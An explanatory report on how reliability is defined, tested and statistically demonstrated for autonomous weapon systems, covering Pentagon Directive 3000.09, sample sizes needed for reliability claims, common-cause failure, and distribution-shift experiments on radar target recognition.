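# Assuring the reliability of autonomous weapon systems in operational conditions

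## What reliability means for a weapon that selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Navies have carried such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at. Newer designs use machine learning, in which a program infers what a target looks like from many example images or signals, and armed forces want to use them where jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. An officer who fields one needs to know how often it will do its job and how often it will attack something it shouldn't. Testers can measure both rates on a range, but they cannot fully reproduce a war there, especially an enemy who studies the weapon and looks for ways to make it fail. Engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence, based on evidence, that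 a system will behave as required in its intended use.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy usually called Directive 3000.09. The definition is based on the operator's role in choosing targets. The machine's sophistication hardly matters, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

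The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US and allied warships, fits the definition because it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the directive's first version, says the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system have several modes of varying autonomy. In their most automatic modes, they engage incoming missiles unless the crew stops them. Israel's Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives onto it. Nobody supervises a Harpy after launch, whereas the crews of the other three systems can watch an engagement and break it off.

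A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, the gunner locks the seeker onto one tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself. With the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, a pilot picks an aircraft on the radar screen, and the missile flies towards it and switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight.

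The Department of Defense counts a missile that locks on after launch, such as the AMRAAM, as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when the seeker turns on. Whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore depends partly on the pilot's timing and on who else is flying nearby. The department also distinguishes a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, from a general class, such as a model of tank. A drone ordered to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the valley.

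Autonomy is also distinct from AI, though according to Lawfare the 2012 version of the directive did not distinguish them. The Phalanx fires by fixed rules and needs no machine learning. A weapon remains semi-autonomous, at least under the current definition, if a neural network only suggests targets to a soldier. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions. The dispute matters for reliability because the boundary of the system determines which errors count as its failures. If the software proposes a school as a target and an officer approves the strike, a narrow boundary attributes the error to the officer rather than the weapon.

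### Four kinds of failure

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A reliability figure can't be interpreted without these details, because "98% reliable" could describe a radio over ten hours in a temperate climate or over ten minutes in a laboratory.

For a simple device, "what is required" is usually clear, and a test ends in success or failure. A weapon that selects its own targets can fail in at least four ways, which differ in how serious they are and in how a tester has to count them.

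| Failure | Example | Usual cost | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not function | The battery is flat, or the fuse is a dud | A wasted weapon; for a ship's last defence, perhaps the ship | Launches or calls to fire |
| Misses | The seeker overlooks the tank, or the warhead lands beside it | A surviving enemy, and damage to whatever stood there | Real targets the weapon meets |
| Attacks the wrong thing (a false engagement) | The seeker takes a bus for a troop carrier | Civilian or friendly deaths | Non-targets the weapon meets |
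| Continues when it should stop | The crew sends an abort signal and the drone attacks anyway | As for a false engagement, possibly several times over | Occasions on which it should stop |

A single reliability percentage does not show how a weapon fails. Suppose two weapons are each launched 100 times. The first succeeds 90 times and fails to start 10 times. The second succeeds 95 times, fails to start once and attacks the wrong vehicle 4 times. The second has the higher success rate, but few commanders would want to use it near a town because it sometimes attacks the wrong target.

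Designers can also reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of another. A recognition program typically gives each object a score, and the weapon attacks objects that score above a threshold. If designers raise the threshold, the weapon makes fewer false engagements but overlooks more real targets. A threshold so high that the weapon never fired would eliminate false engagements. The Department of Defense ruled out this way of minimising failure in 2023, when it added to its definition of failure that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. "Unintended engagements" is the department's term for false engagements, and it also covers unacceptable collateral damage.

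The third row of the table implies that the share of a weapon's attacks that are false engagements can change even when the weapon does not. Suppose a program recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a range with 10 tanks and 10 trucks, it will attack on average 9.5 tanks and 0.1 trucks, so about 1% of its attacks are false engagements. In a district with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same program will attack on average 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its attacks are false engagements. The difference comes from the operational profile, the mix of situations that a system meets in use. A figure from the range is therefore of little use for predicting performance in the district unless the testers know both profiles.

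Reliability in this sense covers only performance under the stated conditions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, uses "robustness" to mean maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A weapon can have excellent reliability and poor robustness, which matters because war often exposes weapons to conditions they were not intended for.

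A flaw in a recognition program is present in every copy, so a second drone with the same program does not protect against it. When one fault or condition makes several copies or safeguards fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Wear, by contrast, usually makes weapons fail one at a time, so a force that launches ten can expect most of them to work.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

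Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need, so it can reveal that the specification itself was wrong. Suppose a drone's specification requires it to correctly recognize 95% of a fixed set of tank photographs. A drone that scores 96% passes verification. But if the enemy covers tanks with nets and branches and none of the photographs shows a net, the drone may still be useless, and only validation can reveal that.

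Engineers run developmental tests to find faults and check the design against the specification. They might fly a drone at the same parked tank fifty times, changing only the altitude, so that they can tell what caused each miss. In an operational test, typical military users operate a production-like system in conditions meant to resemble combat. For example, an ordinary infantry company plans an attack, launches the drones itself and faces other soldiers who hide. Engineers learn less from each flight because so much varies at once, but the flights more closely resemble actual use.

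In the United States, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. The defence secretary sharply cut the Director's office in 2025. For drones, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that two newer bodies have these roles. A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems is responsible for developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, so the task force would be testing the same drones it deploys.

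### How war differs from a test

An adapting enemy is the hardest difference to deal with, because it undermines the idea of a fixed probability. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly in 99% of a large and varied set of test scenes. If chance picks the scenes in war as it did in the test, the program will be wrong about once in a hundred scenes. But the enemy may work out what the scenes it gets wrong have in common, such as a tarpaulin over the vehicle's roof, and then put a tarpaulin on every vehicle. The error rate then climbs towards 100%. Soldiers who play the enemy in an exercise can try such tricks too, but they have only days to find them, while a real enemy has months and can take apart wrecked drones.

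A jammer blocks a radio or satellite navigation signal with noise, and a spoofer sends a false signal that the weapon treats as real. In peacetime, testers can jam or spoof signals only in limited places and at limited times, because airliners and phones use the same satellites.

Fog, dust and snow change what a sensor receives. Even on a clear day, a vehicle can fade from a heat-sensing camera's image around sunrise and sunset, when it and the ground behind it can reach the same temperature.

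Civilians cannot safely be present on test ranges, so testers use dummies and parked cars. These do not reproduce how civilians may behave, such as fleeing in lorries, carrying farm tools that look like rifles or running towards an explosion to help the wounded.

Weapons are often new when tested, with the maker's technicians close by, but those used in war may be worn from months in a damp container or a jolting truck.

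**Tired crews.** People who have hardly slept type in wrong coordinates, select the wrong mode and accept what the screen proposes.

Quick software updates are probably the best answer to an enemy who adapts, but each one makes earlier test results a little less relevant. The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and to check after a change that no critical safety feature has got worse. A force that updates its drones every week has to finish that check within a week.

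### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive sets out the testing that a weapon must go through and the cases in which senior officials must approve it, but it bans no type of weapon. Under the 2023 text, verification, validation and both kinds of test have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets three requirements. It must function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. It must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

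Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Several groups are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against objects rather than people, as Phalanx and Patriot usually do. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Exempt weapons and those granted a waiver must still meet the testing rules, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. Scharre considers this addition particularly important.

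Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. This may not always happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The survey is weak evidence, because only some of the ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage.

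The best-known change in wording concerns the standard of proof. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 revision changed this to "will provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, played down the revision as a whole, referring to "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023), which he attributed to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years.

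Scharre is right that the new wording is softer, but the old wording required something no tester can deliver, since no finite number of trials ensures success in the next one. Evidence can at least build confidence by degrees, but the directive does not put a number on how much is "sufficient". It ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It also assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set any. Some of the stronger language remains, as the section on testing still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The phrase about "realistic and practicable" countermeasures was also new in 2023, and it leaves testers to judge which enemy countermeasures are realistic enough to try.

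The 2023 text of the directive may soon be replaced. NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update could loosen or tighten the directive's requirements, since the memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems".

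By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no public report of a new version of the directive had appeared. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to it, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the notice need not become public immediately. The department has been working on a related project, a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but does not mention a revision of the directive.

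Under the 2023 wording, the question is therefore still how much confidence the evidence gives that a weapon will function as anticipated in a real operational environment, against an enemy who adapts to it.

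## Statistical theory: how many tests a reliability claim needs

Statisticians can quantify confidence in a weapon's reliability, although Directive 3000.09 does not. The figure depends on how many trials the weapon has undergone, how many it failed, and how closely the trials resembled the use commanders intend.

### The zero-failure bound

Take a weapon that passes every trial. If it fails with probability p in each use, the chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This holds as long as the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the odds in the others. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a weapon with a failure rate of p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

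(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, n is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. When p is small, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, n trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A drone that has flown 100 missions without a failure has a failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

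| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

One failure therefore raises the number of trials needed by nearly 60%. If an army has planned 299 launches and one fails, it can claim a failure rate below about 1.6% instead of 1%. It can't repeat the test until a run has no failures, because a weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing any one run of 299 without a failure, but about a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five runs.

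The "95%" means that a system worse than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the system is good enough. A good weapon may also not pass the test. One that fails 1 time in 1,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

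A trial also has to allow the kind of failure that the claim is about. Launching a drone 299 times at tanks on an empty range does not show how often it would attack a bus.

### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

For some claims, the number of tests needed is practical. An army that accepts a drone failing to start in 5% of launches needs 59 launches without a failure. False engagements have to be much rarer. Suppose an air defence battery tracks 500 airliners a day for 200 days, or 100,000 in all. To keep the expected number of airliners it attacks below one, its error rate must be below 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 tracks without an error. Engineers can run that many in simulation, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches wartime conditions.

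Tate and Sparrow (2018) observe in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that nobody tries to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. Armies manage that risk by screening and training soldiers. If a weapon chooses its own targets, its design has to manage the risk, and someone has to produce convincing evidence that it does.

Civil aviation faced a more extreme form of the problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give them only a crude estimate of the failure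 rate.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. At ten inputs a second, testing takes over a million years, but at one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, it takes 16 days. A weapon that decides whether to fire only a few times per mission might meet the first condition, but engineers can only run tests that fast on a computer. A live trial with a vehicle, a crew and a range takes hours.

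*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. If software has run for a time T without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the observer should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing at T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000.

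The international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Weapons don't usually have to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion failure requirement. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because protection against the enemy calls for sophisticated technology. But showing an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would still take 300,000 live missile firings, which no armed force will carry out.

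### What prior evidence buys

Testers usually know something about a weapon before its first trial, because engineers have reviewed the design, tried the parts and watched earlier models in service. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. An assessor first uses the evidence to state a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. Applying Bayes' theorem then shifts probability towards the rates that best fit the test results.

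When a test produces few failures or none, the choice of prior can largely settle the answer, so a careless choice is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to limit the damage. The assessor states only a belief that he or she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no worse than the design goal, g". The remaining 10% could lie anywhere above g. The method puts all of it where it hurts the claim most. After a test without failures, that is just above the claimed limit, p, where a weapon is bad enough to make the claim false but good enough to have a fair chance of passing. After n trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

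0.9(1 − g)^n / [0.9(1 − g)^n + 0.1(1 − p)^n]

An assessor who is already 90% sure that a weapon meets a design goal of 1 failure in 100,000 trials needs 755 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure bound. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start that the weapon meets the goal, the number rises to 5,191.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, a company needs 275 million miles without a death if it uses classical statistics. It needs 69 million if it starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if it is only 10% sure.

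A strong prior can reduce the testing needed by three-quarters, but someone has to justify it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car, built without machine learning so that engineers can verify it by established methods. A weapon can carry something similar, such as fixed code that blocks firing outside a set area, but that code can't distinguish a bus from a troop carrier inside the area. For the recognition program, an assessor would have to be 90% sure that it is a hundred times better than the claim before any test has shown that it meets the claim. It is hard to see what evidence would justify that confidence.

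Littlewood and Strigini had already raised this objection. In their example, an assessor wants an even chance that software will run for a million hours without failing, but is only willing to test it for 1,000 hours. The assessor essentially has to believe in that even chance before testing begins. A developer's good record doesn't make up for the missing test time. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6 in 7 after five successes.

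A strong prior also increases the testing needed after a failure. Suppose a company wants to support a claim of at most about 4 deaths per billion miles, and one death occurs. It needs 1.15 billion miles under a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, but 3.9 billion under the conservative method with the 90% prior. The death is strong evidence against the belief that the car was almost perfect, which the company had relied on to reduce the miles needed.

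### The operational profile

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the weapon's uses. Suppose a drone fails in 1% of uses in clear conditions and in 30% of uses under jamming. If 90% of test flights are clear and 10% are jammed, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. In a battle where the enemy jams 80% of flights, the rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.2%, about six times the rate in testing.

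A test without failures can hide the same weakness. If 299 flights in the 90/10 mix all succeed, testers can claim a failure rate below 1% for that mix. But only about 30 of those flights took place under jamming, which is enough to claim only that the failure rate under jamming is below about 10%.

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting results for each condition separately, so that a commander can weight them by the mix of conditions expected in the coming battle. This works only for conditions that the testers thought of and tried often enough. The enemy also controls part of the mix and has an incentive to jam wherever jamming works, so 30% is a safer planning figure than any average.

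Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no method for testing software in one environment and predicting its reliability in another, because they could not measure how much "stress" an environment puts on software. A bridge builder can allow for a heavier load by adding steel, but there is no obvious equivalent for software.

### Base rates

The mix of objects matters as well as the mix of conditions, as the earlier example of tanks among civilian vehicles showed. A better recogniser might flag 99% of hostile objects (its sensitivity) and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines precision as the share of alarms that are correct.

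Suppose the recogniser, which is 99% accurate on both hostile and harmless objects, examines 20,000 objects. If half are hostile, it raises 9,900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 1 in 200 is hostile, there are 100 hostile objects and 19,900 harmless ones. With the same accuracy, it raises 99 correct alarms and 199 false ones, so its precision is 33%. A weapon that fired on every alarm would then make about two out of three attacks against harmless objects.

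To restore a precision of 99% where 1 object in 200 is hostile, the recogniser could raise only one false alarm among the 19,900 harmless objects. That is a false positive rate of about 0.005%, 200 times lower than before. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/p rule, testers would have to show the recogniser about 60,000 harmless objects without an error.

A second look at each object would probably repeat many of the first look's errors, because a program that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is likely to make the same mistake when it looks at the same bus a second later. If the errors in the two looks were independent, only 1% of 1% of harmless objects, or about two objects, would pass both, and precision would return to 98%.

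### Too many situations to test

Testers need statistics because they can't try every situation. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists what can vary: weather, terrain, background clutter, the enemy's actions, and the number and roles of friendly forces. It puts the number of possible combinations in the range of "billions to trillions". Ten factors with ten values each make 10 billion combinations, which would take about 19,000 years to test at one a minute. Engineers call the set of combinations the state space.

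For simpler products, engineers use a branch of statistics called design of experiments, in which they test a few well-chosen combinations of conditions and infer how the product will perform in the rest. Tate and Sparrow illustrate it with a car tyre. Nobody can test a tyre on every surface, in every curve and at every temperature, but engineers know from physics which factors matter and how grip changes with each, so they can infer that a tyre that grips at 10°C and at 20°C will also grip at 15°C.

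The method solves the problem only if testers know which factors affect performance, there aren't too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it might change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomous systems will generally not meet all these conditions. Engineers have no theory for predicting which features of a scene will affect a neural network's output, and small changes to an image can alter how the network classifies it.

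Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, go further and call it impossible to test even a representative sample of the combinations. One reason they give is that testers probably won't know how often each situation will occur, "even in the absence of an adversary". This is the main obstacle, because nobody can draw situations at random from a war that has not happened. The number of possible situations is not an obstacle by itself, because the zero-failure bound does not depend on it. If 299 randomly drawn situations produce no failures, they support the same reliability claim whether they come from a thousand possible situations or a trillion.

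Tate and Sparrow recommend tools that direct testing towards situations where problems are likely. This finds more faults per test, but it cannot provide a failure rate, because the tool selects situations for their difficulty. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between finding faults and estimating how often they will occur.

Testers can also study how the weapon makes decisions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) argues that testers can't draw conclusions about untested situations from a "black box", a system whose workings they cannot see. It recommends building and checking a model of what drives the system's decisions. If testers knew that a recogniser relied on the outline of a turret, for example, they could predict that a tarpaulin over the turret would defeat it, and they wouldn't need to test every kind of tarpaulin.

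### Growth models and software updates

When a weapon fails during testing, engineers look for the cause, fix it and continue testing, so 299 trials may involve a dozen slightly different versions. Reliability growth models let them use the results from all the trials. Quanterion's *Models Commonly Used to Measure Reliability Growth* names the Duane and Crow-AMSAA models among the most common.

In the 1960s, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the cumulative failure rate of several machines fell along a straight line when he plotted it against total test time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this pattern into a statistical model. The expected number of failures by time t is λt^β, and the failure rate at time t is λβt^(β−1). Engineers estimate λ and β from the times of past failures. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA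 (NHPP)* explains that the failure rate is constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, with time in hours, engineers expect 10 failures in the first 100 hours, and by then the weapon is failing once every 20 hours. After 400 hours they expect 20 failures in total, and the weapon is failing once every 40 hours. They have to test for four times as long to halve the failure rate.

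Real data show similar diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test record of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In one set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

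Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. On that curve, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Armed forces often stop far short of such targets. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the perceived urgency of new technology often leads the Pentagon to field systems that have not demonstrated adequate reliability.

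A reliability growth model is reasonable when each repair removes one fault without affecting the rest of the machine and test conditions stay steady. Retraining a neural network changes weights that affect its response to many different inputs, so an update that teaches a drone to recognise tanks under nets may also make it worse at telling tractors from tanks. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in ordinary software a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and the only way they saw to rule this out was to run the new version for a long time without a failure. An adapting enemy also invalidates the model, because the failure rate can rise while engineers are still fixing faults.

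Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a system needs after an update, given the evidence from the previous version. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million miles its strong prior required. If the company is certain the second version is at least as safe, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million more. The same figures apply if the company moves the unchanged car to a new city.

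In practice, engineers rely on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that nothing has got worse. These tests can miss faults that an update introduces. A force that updated its drones weekly would need 428 failure-free trials a day to show after each update that they fail less than 1 time in 1,000.

### Common-cause failure

Military testing violates the assumption of independence more easily than any other. Suppose a drone can't find targets in fog, and fog covers the range on 30% of days. If the testers fly all 299 missions on one day, they have a 70% chance of seeing no failures. Flying 3,000 missions that day would not improve their evidence, because the missions all share the same weather and are in effect one trial.

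Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied how a slight doubt about whether tests are independent affects an assessor's confidence in a system. In one calculation, the assessor allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As tests without a failure accumulated, conservative confidence in the system rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the system is good, but also that the tests were too easy or too alike, or that the testers missed failures.

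*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore advises assessors to gather enough other evidence before they begin, because with weak evidence each further success can increase their doubts. These are worst-case calculations and don't mean that testers should prefer shorter tests, but they are a reason for testers to spread trials over different days, places and opponents, and to check that they would notice a failure.

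In combat, the same dependence can make a whole salvo fail. Suppose a force sends four drones at one target and each fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail in about 1 attack in 160,000. But if, in 1% of attacks, the enemy uses camouflage that defeats the drones' shared recognition program, all four fail in at least 1 attack in 100. Sparrow and colleagues warn that such failures could occur across a whole force, possibly at the same moment.

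False engagements can cluster too. If each of 1,000 drones has a 1% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on a given day, the average is 10 such attacks a day. If the errors are independent, there would be between 4 and 17 attacks on most days. If they all share one cause, there might be none for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth.

Using different programs in different drones, or making several programs vote before a weapon fires, helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers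 who work separately tend to make mistakes in the same places.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using several versions of a program brings some gain in reliability over using one, though researchers disagree about how much. Recognition programs can also share weaknesses in their training data. If two companies write separate code but neither has photographs of tanks under nets, both programs may miss the same tank.

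## Laboratory experiments: how target recognition fails on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers cannot sample situations from a future war, but they can change one condition in the images given to a recognition program and measure how much accuracy it loses. These experiments are cheap because they need only stored images and a computer. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, accuracy fell by more than half when the surroundings, distance or viewing angle changed.

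### From pixels to a label and a score

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness at each point. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a row of wheels. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with labels that people supplied and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should use, so it may rely on any pattern that distinguishes training images with different labels.

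Radar recognisers work in much the same way. A synthetic-aperture radar combines the echoes it receives along an aircraft's flight path into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. Metal edges and corners show up as bright points.

The last layer produces one raw score, z, for each class the network knows. A common final step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

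score for class i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all known classes j)

Suppose a network is trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and buses, and a photograph of a tank produces raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those classes. Softmax gives "tank" a score of about 98%. Now suppose a combine harvester, a type of vehicle absent from its training data, matches all three classes poorly and produces raw scores of 2, −2 and −3. The gaps between the raw scores are the same, so "tank" again gets about 98%. The softmax score compares the known classes with one another and does not measure how well any of them fits the image.

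Some detectors score each class separately, so they can give an unfamiliar object a low score for every class. But a harvester that shares the patterns a detector relies on to identify tanks will still score highly as a tank. Engineers can add a separate check that flags unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such checks at length.

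### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues define several kinds, using x for the input, y for its correct label and p for probability.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. If engineers train a recogniser on summer photographs and an army uses it in snow, the images look different, but the recogniser should still label a tank as a tank. A dirty lens or a lower flight path can also cause a covariate shift.

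In a label shift, the share of each class, p(y), changes while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. For example, civilian cars might make up half the vehicles in the training images but 99% of those on a road during an evacuation. A larger share of alarms would then be false, as in the base-rate example. Hodge and colleagues also count it as a label shift when a new class appears, such as an enemy vehicle that entered service after training.

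In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. If an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, the correct label for identical images changes from "hostile" to "friendly". Better photographs of tanks cannot fix this, because they don't show which side is using the tank.

Most experiments study covariate shift, which researchers can create simply by holding back the images taken under one condition.

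### New scenes and angles in radar images

For more than 25 years, researchers have compared radar recognition systems on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, so a network can get much of its score without using the vehicle. Researchers had been warning of this since 2004, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

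*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger radar data set of the same name, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. Shaya trained a network on images from two open sites. The network scored 96.8% on new images from those sites and 22.8% on images from cluttered sites (a city, a factory and a wood).

The background explains only part of that fall in accuracy. When Shaya blanked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy at the cluttered sites rose to 30.8%, so the surroundings had caused some of the errors. With the same masking, however, accuracy at the open sites was 94.7%. The ground left inside the square may account for some of the remaining gap. Buildings and trees also change the radar image of the vehicle itself by blocking the beam or adding their own echoes.

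Shaya also varied the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. Networks that trained on images from a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. *ATRNet-STAR*, which used more training images, reports a similar decline. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, which is a likely cause of the decline.

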